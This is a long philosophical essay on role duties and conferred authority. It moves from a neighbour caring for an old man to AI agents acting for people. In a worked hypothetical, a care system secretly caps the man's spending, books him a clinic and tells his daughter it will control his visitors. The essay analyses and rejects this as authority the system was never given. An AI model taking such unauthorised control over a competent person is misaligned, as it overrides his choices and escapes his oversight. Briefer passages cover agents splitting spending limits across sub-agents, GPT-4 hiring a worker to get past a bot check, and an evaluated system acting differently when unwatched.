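In *Morality and Role Obligations*, Moreau agrees that people are born into many roles and cannot leave them without great sacrifice. She thinks roles create duties in more than one way. Some make a vague duty definite, as when a tax system sets how much citizens must pay towards helping others. Others create duties by giving one person power over another. An army officer knows the terrain and the plan, and her soldiers have to obey her, so she owes them special care that she cannot delegate to someone who happens to be better placed. The officer owes them this even in an unjust war. If she decides that she must stop fighting, she should guide them to safety and explain her decision before she leaves.

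This applies rather well to the neighbour in the version where the chemist hands her the tablets and the surgery rings her about appointments. Her position gives her some control over the man's health, so she owes him more care than other people on the street do, whether or not she should have had the position. If she resigns, she should at least make sure someone else has the tablets. Moreau's argument gives the neighbour no new claim to the power, because it derives the officer's duty from a power, whereas Locke derived the parent's power from a duty.

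Moreau also worries about how roles affect the people in them. She observes that when Italian parents are expected to house their adult children until marriage, fathers need only allow it, while mothers do the cooking and cleaning. Daughters often have to do more for ageing parents than sons do. Moreau thinks a woman can really have such a duty and still have a complaint about having it, but that it is not a moral duty at all if it fails to treat her life as equal in value to other people's. She admits she does not know exactly where to draw this line.

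Roles can also change which considerations a person should act on. *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell 2025) discusses Linda Keen, the head of Canada's nuclear safety regulator, who refused in 2007 to let a reactor restart without earthquake-safe backup power for its pumps. The reactor made isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals were running short. Parliament unanimously overruled her, and the government later removed her from her post. Russell assumes that Parliament weighed the risks correctly but still thinks Keen was right, because her job was to consider only nuclear safety. He calls this kind of restriction "filtering". It extends Raz's idea of exclusionary reasons from orders to roles, whose rules exclude some reasons and leave others in force.

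A guardian's role similarly requires her to set some reasons aside. When she decides whether to sell the man's house to pay for his care, she should ignore his daughter's hope of inheriting it, although he might have given that great weight if he could still decide. Some roles also permit people to set reasons aside without requiring them to. Russell's example is a fictional tobacco lobbyist who acts within his rights but is still open to criticism for how he uses them. A guardian who always chose the permitted option that suited her own timetable would deserve similar criticism.

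Arthur Applbaum, whom Russell quotes, doubts that institutions can ordinarily "mint moral permissions to do what otherwise would be prohibited". He thinks someone in a role still faces every reason that applies to her as a person. If a confused man fights off his guardian when she tries to wash him, Applbaum would want her to justify using force by the danger of infection, not by her title. Russell could agree about this case, since the guardian's role need not exclude the man's distress from the reasons she considers. On Russell's account, a role can exclude reasons only if it is legitimate, so a neighbour who has appointed herself guardian, and has no legitimate role, must weigh every reason. He says little about how a role becomes legitimate.

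The requirement to accept a role of care differs between the carer and the person receiving care. Paid carers have to accept the job, but a daughter may owe her father some care without having accepted anything. Courts seldom appoint unwilling guardians, which is sensible because a reluctant guardian would probably do the job badly. The person receiving care must accept the arrangement if competent, but a baby cannot do so.

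### Four versions of the neighbour case

The table below gives the most plausible moral position, with the law as a guide. It assumes throughout that the neighbour is honest and reasonably capable.

| Version | What the neighbour gains, and from whom | What she owes, and why | What changes for the man and his daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is competent and refuses | No permission, power or authority | She must respect his refusal. If he or his daughter already relies on her, she must stop safely and tell them | No new duties. He keeps control of his body, his house and his visitors |
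| He is unconscious | Temporary permission, from the emergency, to enter, give first aid and get help | Reasonable care, because she has taken charge, and respect for any wishes she knows of | He may owe her for necessary expenses. His daughter must not obstruct the help, because of what she already owes him |
| He has a lasting incapacity and a court appoints her | Power, from the court, to make the decisions listed in its order | Loyalty and care towards him, and reports to the court, because she accepted the office | Doctors and banks must treat her valid decisions as his. His daughter must respect them but can challenge them |
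| He asks her to help | Permission, from him, to do what he asked, plus any power or authority he chooses to give her | Whatever she agreed to do, done with care | His daughter must respect his arrangements for his own home. He can normally end them |

If the man is competent and refuses help, Raz's independence condition probably protects his choice, even if the neighbour is right that he will fall again unless somebody helps him on the stairs. The other positions reach the same answer more directly. The neighbour can still tell him that he is being foolish and offer again next week.

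The unconscious man may wake up and tell her to leave him alone. If he is thinking clearly, her permission to treat him ends. If he has hit his head and does not know what year it is, she can reasonably stay until the ambulance comes, because she cannot yet tell whether he is refusing or just confused. Siegrist's case suggests that she should not put him to bed and go home.

The court's appointment gives the neighbour the most power, but it may hardly change the man's own duties. She can now let a surgeon operate on him or his bank pay out his money, as he once could himself. If he has advanced dementia, he cannot understand an instruction to eat at noon, and it makes little sense to say that he does wrong by pushing his plate away. She can still decide when to serve lunch, which is what he needs from her. Murphy doubts whether children benefit from a duty to obey their parents, and the same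 doubt seems to apply to this man.

In the last version, the man might say, "Could you do something about my meals?" This permits her to use his kitchen and, once she agrees, gives her a duty to feed him, but it does not give him a duty to eat what she cooks. She would have authority over his lunch only if he gave her that too, as he did when he told her to put it on the table at noon and promised to come. Even then, if he wants her to keep deciding after he no longer can, he should appoint her in the legally required form while he is still competent. Otherwise she may have to ask a judge, who might appoint his daughter instead.

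## Whether an AI system can hold authority that others confer on it

Suppose the old man gets an AI agent, a program that can carry out whole tasks on his computer with little supervision. It orders his groceries, pays his bills and answers his messages. Then it sends his daughter a message telling her not to come on Tuesday. The man can forbid his daughter to enter his house, but whether this message does so depends on how it came about.

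He may have decided about Tuesday himself and asked the agent to tell her. He is then using the agent to exercise his own authority, and its message binds her just as a letter from him would. This requires only that the decision is his to make, that he has made it, and that the message conveys it correctly.

A person may also tell an AI agent to schedule his visitors for the week and let it choose the days. The authority is still his, but he has delegated its use. The agent acts with his authority only if he has a power he can delegate, he actually delegates it, and the agent stays within the limits he sets.

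Or he may have said nothing about visitors, and the agent noticed that he sleeps badly after weekday visits and told his daughter to stay away. Its instruction could bind her only if the agent had authority over his visitors in its own right, as a court-appointed guardian can have over his money.

Someone can hold authority in her own right even though other people conferred it on her. In countries where a minister appoints the judges, the minister cannot sentence anyone, so a judge who passes sentence is not exercising the minister's authority. Her office has its own powers, which she can use against the minister. A delegate lacks this independence from her principal, the person she acts for, who can normally overrule or dismiss her. An AI system could likewise hold authority of its own that people conferred on it, but it would have to be the kind of thing that can hold an office.

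Lawyers mostly treat today's AI systems as tools. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that a legal agent and her principal must both agree to their relationship, and that software cannot agree to anything. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that American law also requires an agent to have legal capacity. All three still find agency law useful because it deals with what can go wrong when one party acts for another.

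The word "tool" does not quite fit the man's second message, however, because he never chose Tuesday. A closer comparison may be a father who sends his ten-year-old daughter to the shop with some money and vague instructions. The shopkeeper can hold him to what she buys, although nobody could sue her for bungling the errand. It seems, then, that someone can commit another person without being able to owe him the duties of an adult agent, who must act with loyalty and care and pay if she fails him. Neither the child nor the software has these duties. Kolt thinks the evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests is limited but growing. He adds that they may fail to serve their users even without such interests, because profit-making companies build them.

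### What the agent may do in the man's name

In law, an agent has actual authority to do what her principal tells her to do and anything else she reasonably believes his instructions cover. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who hands his assistant an urgent document at three in the afternoon, tells her to get it to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone before she can ask anything. She sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. She probably had the authority to choose FedEx, because he stressed the urgency and did not mention the cost.

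Instructions to AI agents can leave many decisions open. Kolt discusses the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not say which website to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent would have to work out what the user probably wanted, and sometimes go back and ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often.

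The legal test depends on both what the agent believed and what it was reasonable to believe. An assistant who thinks her boss would never agree to FedEx has no authority to use it, even if anyone else would have thought he would agree. People disagree about whether software believes anything. We could ask only what a reasonable person with the same instructions and information would have believed, but that would remove the part of the test that catches dishonest agents.

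Apparent authority protects the people an agent deals with. It exists when a principal's own words or conduct lead someone else reasonably to believe that the agent acts for him. Suppose the man tells his grocer that the AI agent does all his ordering, then privately limits it to £50 a week. If we extend the idea to software and the agent orders £80 of food, he probably has to pay, even though he never authorised the order. Because the impression must come from him, the neighbour cannot acquire apparent authority over his groceries just by telling the grocer that she is in charge.

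This is the closest agency law comes to basing authority on recognition, but it exists to protect the grocer. It binds the man to the purchase but does not permit the agent to exceed its limit.

When a company's own software misleads someone, courts may not need the idea that an AI system can hold conferred authority. Desai and Riedl discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a chatbot misinformed a passenger about a fare. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. The Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so the airline itself had misinformed the passenger.

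The man also cannot delegate more authority than he has. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that a delegate needs no new entitlement, because it exercises one that the principal already holds. They conclude that if the man may use a website, there should be a strong presumption that his agent may use it for him. Many platforms' terms of service forbid this. Pattison and colleagues see an American standard emerging in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, under which both the user and the platform must authorise the agent.

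The argument explains why the agent needs no account of its own, but it leaves open what the man's entitlement includes. A guest invited to dinner cannot send his cousin instead, but someone with a train ticket can usually have a friend collect it. Pattison and colleagues would let a platform restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means, which makes using a website more like collecting the ticket. That may be a good policy, but the case for it depends on weighing the user's interests against the platform's, not on the nature of delegation.

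### Sub-agents and emergencies

An agent cannot normally pass the job on to someone else. According to Kolt, American law makes two main exceptions. An agent may appoint a sub-agent if she reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that he consents. She may also appoint one in an emergency if she cannot reach the principal and must act to protect his interests.

AI agents can easily create sub-agents, as the early program AutoGPT did. Suppose the man's agent splits the week's shopping among ten copies of itself and gives each the same £50 limit. Together they could spend £500 without any copy exceeding its limit. But the first agent had only £50 to spend, so it could not pass on more than that in total. A human agent would also be responsible to the man for what her sub-agents did. If the agent is software, that responsibility has to fall on somebody else, presumably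 the person who deployed it or the company that built it.

Kolt also asks whether an AI agent should be able to hire people. Researchers have already used OpenAI's GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When a human agent hides that she is acting for someone else, the law lets the other party enforce the deal against her. The worker could not enforce a deal against a program, so he would have nobody to ask for payment until he found out whose program it was.

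In an emergency, the doctrine of agency of necessity sometimes allows an agent to do more than anyone has authorised. The traditional example is a ship's captain who sells a rotting cargo because he cannot reach its owner. The doctrine has strict limits. In *Springer v. Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company sold a delayed load of tomatoes before they spoiled and had to compensate the owner, because it could have contacted him first.

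An AI agent can send a message in under a second, but the man may take an hour to read it. If a pipe has burst in his kitchen, an hour is too long, and the agent could reasonably call a plumber. If an offer on tomatoes ends in ten minutes, he may miss a bargain, but that is hardly an emergency. The agent's decision to act without him should depend on how bad the harm would be and whether he could answer in time to prevent it. Being able to act faster than he can is not enough to justify it, because the agent will nearly always be faster.

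### Lessons from administrative law

People may want to delegate much more than shopping. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, discusses letting AI systems decide how to govern AI, such as how capable a new model must be before its developer has to fully evaluate its risks. He looks for guidance in the American law on administrative agencies. These agencies usually know more about their subject than the legislature that creates them or the courts that review their decisions, and they can drift from their original purpose.

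When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions. On questions of major importance, it must also be especially explicit that it is delegating the decision. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI, should perhaps stay with humans or with AI systems under close human instruction.

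Courts that cannot judge whether a technical decision is correct can still check how the agency reached it. In hard-look review, they ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification devised afterwards. Agencies must also generally announce proposed rules and consider comments from those affected. Caputo would ask the same of AI systems. A system might then do the research and propose a threshold for evaluations, while an accountable person decided whether to accept it.

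The requirement to give reasons is the hardest to transfer, because a language model can write a fluent justification that had no influence on its decision. Kolt calls it an open scientific question whether AI agents accurately communicate what they "know". Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to examine a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning, and so learn more about its reasons than we usually learn about an official's. If they can, we will be relying on their methods, rather than the model's explanation, to establish why it made a decision.

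In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of the statutes that empower them, a change that seems especially relevant to authority. Caputo reads the Court as deciding that deference gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight. Whatever the merits of that decision, a delegate who has the last word on how far her authority extends is close to the neighbour who orders the daughter to obey her orders.

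Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says that administrative law fits many of AI's problems badly. Administrative law also assumes that people have elected a legislature to make such decisions. A company could give its AI system clear principles, check its reasons and consult the public, and still have to show that it was entitled to delegate a decision about public safety.

### What a credential can prove

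When the man's agent contacts the surgery to change an appointment, the receptionist has no easy way to tell whether it really acts for him. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital credential that would identify the agent and the person who authorised it, list what the agent may do and in which contexts, and carry a cryptographic signature that reveals any tampering. The surgery's computer could then verify that the request came from an AI agent acting for this man, and that he had permitted it to change appointments. The system would extend the protocols people already use when they let an app read their calendar.

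A credential can also state what an agent is unable to do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI agent logs in to a patient portal and suggests a diagnosis. The records include a specialist's video, but the agent can process only text. It adds a standard warning that it has not used all the information, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

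Now suppose the neighbour creates a credential, properly signed in her real name, that authorises her AI agent to arrange the old man's visitors. The daughter's computer can confirm that the neighbour granted this permission and that nobody has altered it. None of this gives the neighbour any authority over the visits, so she has none to delegate.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show technical authorisation but not whether anyone validly granted the underlying authority, or who is legally responsible for the agent. It proposes a legal register that would tie each agent to an identifiable person or organisation, along with machine-readable legal terms that a computer would check whenever the agent acted. Such a register might well catch the neighbour if it required a court order or the man's own signature. It would help less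 if he signed without understanding the document, because valid consent depends partly on facts about him that a signature does not record.

A credential can also outlast the authority behind it. If the man lost capacity, an ordinary power of attorney would lapse, but his digital signature would remain valid until it expired or somebody revoked it.

A credential also does not keep an agent within its scope. Blycha and colleagues cite published incidents in which deployed agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. They also mention a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The published incidents show that agents can exceed their scope, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

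Desai and Riedl think that technical limits can often restrain software better than legal penalties restrain people. A human assistant who ignores her £50 limit can still complete the purchase and face the consequences later. If the grocer's system rejects any order above £50 from the man's agent, the agent has neither the authority nor the ability to overspend. This works only for limits that a computer can check, so it can't enforce an instruction to buy "only what he would want".

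### Ships, rivers and persons

The law lets people and organisations hold offices, so whether an AI system could hold authority in its own right may seem to depend on whether it could be a person. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer when it is useful to do so, much as Ásta's umpire confers the status of a strike, rather than as a hidden fact about the system. Communities can also divide the bundle. A farmer may have the right to use land without the right to sell it, and an AI system might be able to make contracts and be liable to penalties without having a vote.

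Leibo and colleagues describe a program that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. When a shipowner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, maritime law allows a court to arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay for the damage. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize the program's money or "arrest" its software. They also discuss the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor to whom they owe care, so its personhood mainly concerns what people owe to it.

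Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, from natural persons, such as human beings. The law creates fictional persons, so a legislature can also abolish them. The law merely recognises natural persons, whose rights rest on facts about them, such as their dignity. On this account, a court that arrests a ship is reaching the absent people who have an interest in it, rather than treating the ship as a person. When the law appears to make a river a person, the legal person must be an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, since no legislature can abolish a river by statute.

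On this view, a legislature could create a fictional person to deal with an AI system's debts, but it could not make the system a natural person by declaring it one, or make a natural person a thing by refusing to recognise her. Leibo and colleagues have more trouble with such a refusal. If personhood is only what a community confers, they can say that a slave-owning society would do better to confer it on everyone, but it is hard to see how they could say the society was mistaken about its slaves.

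Neither account does much to support the authority of an AI system, because nobody has to obey a ship or a river. Companies do give orders, but through people, whom employees can ask for an explanation. If a legislature created a company whose decisions all came from an AI system, the law might treat its instructions to employees as valid, which would give the company legal authority. But an employee who thought an instruction was wrong would still want to know who could answer for it.

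### Whether a machine can answer for what it does

Stein thinks no machine could ever hold authority that others confer on it. He argues that saying something, as opposed to just producing symbols, means taking on commitments that other people can hold you to. A shopkeeper who puts a "closed" sign on her door and goes on selling has to explain herself, and if she keeps selling with the sign up, it becomes meaningless. A calculator that displays 4 has not committed itself to anything that follows from the sum. Stein believes the same is true of even the most complex AI system, because its outputs come from causes and not from a grasp of what follows from what. If he is right, an AI system cannot give an order.

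Stein worries even more about what will happen if people confer personhood on machines anyway. He imagines an AI nanny in a lifelike robot that children come to prefer to any person. Children learn to speak and take responsibility from older people who hold them responsible, and Stein fears that a generation raised mainly by machines would not learn this. He treats this as a possible threat to humanity's survival, which goes well beyond his evidence. But the narrower worry about children does not depend on his view of machines, since a child could become too attached to a robot nanny whether or not it was a person.

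His argument that machines cannot be responsible is less convincing. Human brains also work by cause and effect, yet people draw conclusions and keep commitments. Stein replies, in effect, that people acquire these abilities through a long upbringing among others with similar bodies and nervous systems. That may be how we become responsible, but it does not show that it is the only way.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an AI system can be accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. Behaving correctly is not enough to make it accountable, and is not necessary either, since we blame people when they have broken a norm. A person committed to honesty may sometimes lie, but she is prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism from others, and to try to do better. A system without any such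 commitment merely conforms when it tells the truth, and is incompetent rather than blameworthy when it says something false.

Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will soon be able to identify an AI system's beliefs and desires reliably, so he proposes a behavioural test for commitments, which he calls meta-reflection. A system passes for a given goal if, when its internal limits change, it changes how it thinks so that it keeps doing as well as its resources allow. A chess player does something like this when she runs short of time and stops calculating long sequences of moves. We could cut the memory available to the man's shopping agent and see whether it found another way to keep to the £50 limit, perhaps by writing down a running total. The strength of its commitment would depend on which limitations made it fail.

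Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection is both necessary and sufficient for having a commitment. The claim that it is sufficient is easier to doubt. A skilled con man is also very good at adapting, but he is committed to seeming honest. His behaviour may differ from an honest person's only when he thinks that nobody can check. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that being honest and seeming honest are different goals and that we should test for each, but the evaluators would then have to convince the system that they were not watching.

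Even a system that passed every test would gain no authority by passing. On Owens's account, whoever gives a binding order must answer for what follows, so a system that cannot answer for anything cannot command in his sense. A system that could answer for its orders would be in the same position as the neighbour on the morning of her announcement, when she was a responsible adult but the daughter had no duty to obey her.

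### Whose instructions count

Developers have already had to decide whose instructions their models should follow when people disagree. The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's root rules come first, and nobody else can override them. System-level rules, which OpenAI can vary for particular settings, come second, followed by instructions from the developers who build products with the model, and then those from users. Default guidelines come last, and developers and users can change them even implicitly. An instruction in an email or on a web page has no authority by default, but someone with authority can tell the model to follow it.

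The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives Anthropic the most trust, then "operators", the businesses that build products with Claude, and then users. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users or extend users' permissions up to the operators' own. The order is not strict, because operators may not turn Claude against the users it is serving. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. If an AI agent passes on someone's approval for an action that the agent has no authority to approve, Claude should treat the message only as a report that the person approved it. The ten shopping agents needed the principle behind this rule, that authority to approve things cannot grow as it passes down a chain of agents.

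These rankings determine whose instructions a model follows, not who has authority over the matter. If the neighbour asks a chatbot to plan the old man's week, she is the user, but that doesn't give her authority over his meals. The chatbot would treat an email in which he says he wants to eat at six as information, not as an instruction. Both companies also want their models to consider people outside the conversation, so the chatbot might well suggest that she ask him first.

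It is less clear what entitles a developer to set the ranking. If the model is only a tool, the developer may need little more than ownership. A car manufacturer can make cars that will not start without a key, and nobody thinks it is claiming authority over drivers. Businesses and users also accept the developer's terms, although many users never read them. Their acceptance cannot bind people who have not accepted the terms, such as a daughter who receives messages from her father's agent.

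Anthropic gives a different answer in its constitution. It says that it has priority in matters of safety because current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not because it has any special virtue or wisdom. It adds that a model that chose its own overseer, or chose to have none, would be dangerous. This resembles the case for letting one relative manage the old man's tablets because everyone already relies on her to do it. It is a good reason for the company to oversee its model for now, but a weaker reason for letting the company alone decide how far a business may restrict what its customers can do with a system that very many people use. A Kantian would want a public body to have some part in that decision.

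The question would be harder if a model ever became accountable in Fleig-Goldstein's sense. Ownership would then be a poor justification for the developer's authority over the model, for the same reason it was a poor justification for the master's authority over the slave. Creating the model would not be enough either. Causing a child to exist gives parents duties more clearly than it gives them authority, and Locke thought their power lasted only as long as the child needed it. The developer could ask the model whether it agreed to the arrangement, but its training would have influenced the answer. Anthropic accepts that Claude's endorsement of the constitution is not strong evidence that the company got things right, because training on the document shapes that endorsement.

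## Whether an AI agent can legitimately take on the care of people

Anthropic's constitution deals mainly with who may direct a model. Others have considered the opposite relationship, in which AI systems look after people, and they mostly discuss what the systems would owe those people. But a carer usually has some say over the person being cared for too, and it is not always clear how much say each proposal would give an AI system.

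### Mothers, gardeners and advisers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks developers should stop trying to make superintelligent AI an obedient assistant. "We need to think of AIs as our mothers and us as the babies," he said in a Toronto talk reported by BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. He proposed that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that the systems care more about people than about themselves. He chose the comparison because he thinks babies show how a less intelligent party can control a more intelligent one. He called the idea the best he could do so far.

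A mother decides what her crying baby needs and how to respond, as well as where the baby sleeps and who may hold her. The baby has some control, since crying gets her fed, but she doesn't give orders. Taken literally, Hinton's comparison of AI systems to mothers therefore gives the systems a parent's authority over people as well as a parent's duties. Locke thought parents have this authority because children cannot yet manage without it, and adults do not become children again when something more intelligent appears. Hinton may want AI systems to have only a mother's motives and not her position. That proposal is more attractive, but it leaves open who would make the decisions.

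*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, preprint, November 2026) turns the idea into mathematics for a very small simulated world. A few people get thirsty and ask for water, and each request has a deadline two steps away. A neural network can bring the water or continue its own task, which earns it a reward. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the network can replace it. Before training, Balogh fixes a list of harms that ranks poisoning someone as worse than missing a deadline. A second network, the "mother", then trains the first to grade each action by how much harm would follow even if the first network acted as well as possible afterwards.

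The network may choose only actions with a grade of at least one half, or the best available if none reaches that. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Carrying on with its own task would hurt nobody immediately but leave too little time to fetch clean water, so the network has to replace the water now. Balogh uses a veto because, if the network's own reward could grow without limit, it could outweigh any fixed penalty. This is rather like Raz's idea that a directive excludes some reasons instead of outweighing them. In one set of experiments, the protected networks used no harmful words in 270 episodes involving speech and caused no avoidable harm across 486 episodes. Hinton also believes that a caring system would not want to switch off its own care, but Balogh has no general result about that.

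The veto restricts only what the network itself does, so it works like a duty and gives the network no authority over anyone. But the list of harms does not include bringing water to someone who has refused it. A developer who built a carer for the old man in this way would have to decide whether a tablet he refuses counts as a missed deadline. If it does, the system would do best by its own measure by somehow getting the tablet into him.

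Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed "civic care", which draws on the work of the American political theorist Joan Tronto. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), Tronto divided care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work and seeing how the person responds. She worried that carers come to think they know what people need better than those people do. On her view, care is incomplete until the carer finds out how the help was received.

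Tang would prefer many limited AI systems, each looking after one place or community, and rejects the picture of AI as a gardener who prunes humanity to suit its own fixed preferences. These systems are called *kami*, after the local spirits of Japanese Shinto. One responsible for a river would have no authority over the forest. After a flood, a city's chatbot might help people apply for emergency cash, and each applicant could see how it had used their words and say if it had misunderstood them. Communities would write the rules for their own systems and could change them.

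Critics have told Tang that AI systems with unlimited ambitions would outcompete the limited ones. Tang answers that people can shape conditions to favour defence over attack, but this is more a hope than an established fact. Under civic care, each system has duties and a small say that it borrows from its community, but the old man may disagree with that community. His town could vote to let its system plan pensioners' meals even if he voted against it.

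Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks that people who are looked after by machines could lose the ability to care about things at all. He considers this a more basic loss than the one the computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned about, which is that people may forget how to maintain their own civilisation if machines take over their work. Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that need practice, including letting something unexpected matter to you, putting a vague worry into words, committing yourself without guarantees, and making and keeping the promises by which people do things together. If a system rang the daughter every week, remembered her birthday and apologised to her for her father, it would save him some trouble, but he would get out of practice at being her father.

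So Rousse's view implies a duty not to help too much. He also takes up the writer Brian Christian's observation that carers often act against what someone wants at the moment for the sake of how that person's life goes overall, which could justify more control. Parents act this way, but an AI system that treated adults like this would have a great deal of power over them. Rousse adds that ethical care must respect autonomy, remain accountable and avoid domination, but he does not work out what a system should do when a competent adult wants something that is bad for them.

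Erickson (2026) makes the proposal that gives AI the least say. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* argues that conversational AI should be held to the duties of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor. It would have to act in the user's interests, protect private information and disclose conflicts of interest. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, it would have to disclose this to a user who asked about small-business loans. Some object that a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty, but Erickson replies that the duties could fall on the companies that design and deploy it. The system could refuse to help with self-harm, but it would generally advise users rather than act as a moral authority. If asked about vaping, for instance, it could answer the question and mention the risks.

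Refusing to help someone is different from controlling what he does, as long as he can get help elsewhere. A user can still buy cigarettes if a chatbot won't recommend a brand, but he has to go without if the system controls his bank card and won't pay for them. Erickson is writing about systems that give advice, and a refusal restricts the user much more when the system also runs his affairs.

### Medicines, money and appointments

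Suppose the old man, who is still competent, signs up for a system that does more than his shopping agent did. It reorders his medicines, releases them from a locked dispenser, pays his bills and makes his appointments. The table shows roughly who could authorise each task under English law.

| Task | The man | His daughter | A court | The provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Can let the system order, sort and release them, and can refuse any tablet | Can fill the dispenser if he asks her to, but cannot agree to treatment for him without a power from him or a court | Can decide about his treatment, or appoint someone to decide, if he lacks capacity | Can limit what the dispenser does, but cannot entitle it to medicate him |
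| Money | Can let the system pay from his account, up to any limit he likes | Can spend her own money on him, but needs a power from him or a court to spend his | Can appoint someone to manage his money if he cannot | Can refuse to handle some payments, but has no claim to decide what he buys |
| Appointments | Can let the system book them and share his details | Can arrange her own visits with him, and book for him if he asks | Can settle disputes about whom he sees if he cannot decide | Can connect the system to the surgery's bookings if the surgery agrees |

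While the man is competent, nearly all the system's authority comes from him. His daughter may have chosen the system, set it up and paid the subscription, but none of that lets her authorise it to hold back his tablets. The provider decides what its product can do, but it cannot give itself authority over him through its terms of service.

A court can authorise much more once he loses capacity, but it cannot make the system his deputy. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a deputy must be an adult, or a trust corporation if the powers concern only money and property. The court could appoint the daughter, and she could let the system pay the gas bill, but she would have to answer for what it did.

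### When the system decides that he is declining

Over three months, the man takes his evening tablets late on twenty days, misses a dentist appointment and pays the window cleaner twice. The system concludes that he can no longer manage. It starts blocking any payment over £30 without telling him, and he finds out when the garden centre declines his card. It also books him into a memory clinic and tells his daughter that it will now decide whom he sees and when.

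The bank, the surgery and the chemist accept this because the system's messages have been reliable for a year. If standing depends on recognition, the system may already have some standing. As with the neighbour, the daughter has a practical reason not to rebook her father's appointments without telling the system, but this does not make it wrong for him to spend £40 on roses. The bank's recognition matters mainly because it gives the system control. Once the bank accepts its instructions, the system can block the father's card whether or not he recognises its standing.

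He agreed to let the system pay his bills, but not to let it limit his spending. The provider might argue that he accepted the limit by not replying to a message headed "We've updated your level of support". But the system stepped in because it judged that he could no longer manage his affairs. If that judgment was right, his silence isn't evidence of consent, and if it was wrong, the system could have asked for his consent.

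He could have agreed in advance by saying, when he signed up, "If I start losing track of my money, take over the bills and don't let me spend more than £30 without ringing my daughter." A consent theorist should take this instruction seriously, but someone would still have to decide whether he had started losing track. If he leaves that to the system, he lets it decide how far its own power extends. People do trust old friends in this way, but he would be wise to require his doctor's opinion as well, and to put the instruction in the legally required form.

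The best argument for the system is that it has more information. It records every payment and every late tablet, so it may detect a decline before his daughter or his doctor does. But suppose the provider has 1,000 customers like him, and 50 of them cannot manage their money. If the system detects 90 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, it will flag 45 people who cannot manage and 95 who can. About two thirds of the people whose cards stop working would be competent.

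A better system might wrongly flag only 1 per cent of competent people, or 9 or 10 people alongside the same 45. Someone who bases authority on better judgement should find that much more persuasive, and Raz's independence condition protects the man less as he becomes less able to run his own life. But detecting a decline does not establish what he should do with his money. He may have paid the window cleaner twice because the cleaner's van had broken down. Even if somebody ought to take over, his daughter can be reached by phone, and the provider may have a financial interest in stepping in if it charges more for a higher level of support.

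Accounts based on equal standing focus on what the man can do about the decision. Adams holds that whoever gives an order must accept responsibility for it and be available to hear complaints. The system can explain the limit in seconds, but the man needs a person at the company who will answer for it and can lift it. A Kantian would add that the company is acting on a private judgement about him, however accurate, and that he is entitled to a procedure in which he can give his side. The procedure need not always involve a court, since his refusal should be enough if he is competent.

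The system should still respond to what it has noticed. It can tell him, ask whether it may tell his daughter, and query the second payment to the window cleaner before sending it. If he collapses, it can call an ambulance. Because he relies on it for his tablets, the provider would be wrong to let it stop without warning or to leave it running without checking that it still works. The provider therefore owes him more as he becomes more dependent, but the system gains no further authority over him unless he or a court grants it.

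The hardest case is a man who is getting worse, denies it, and forbids the system to tell anyone. A human carer who was seriously worried might ask a doctor or the local council to assess him, and the provider's staff may have good reason to do the same. This would break a confidence, which needs a strong justification, but asking someone with authority to look into it is a much smaller step than assuming that authority.

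### What studies of AI in care have found

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, studied how people respond to AI in advance care planning, in which people record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. They ran four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68. Participants told a prototype, built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, what they valued and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life, and said whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. They saw the prototype's recommendation and its reasons only after choosing.

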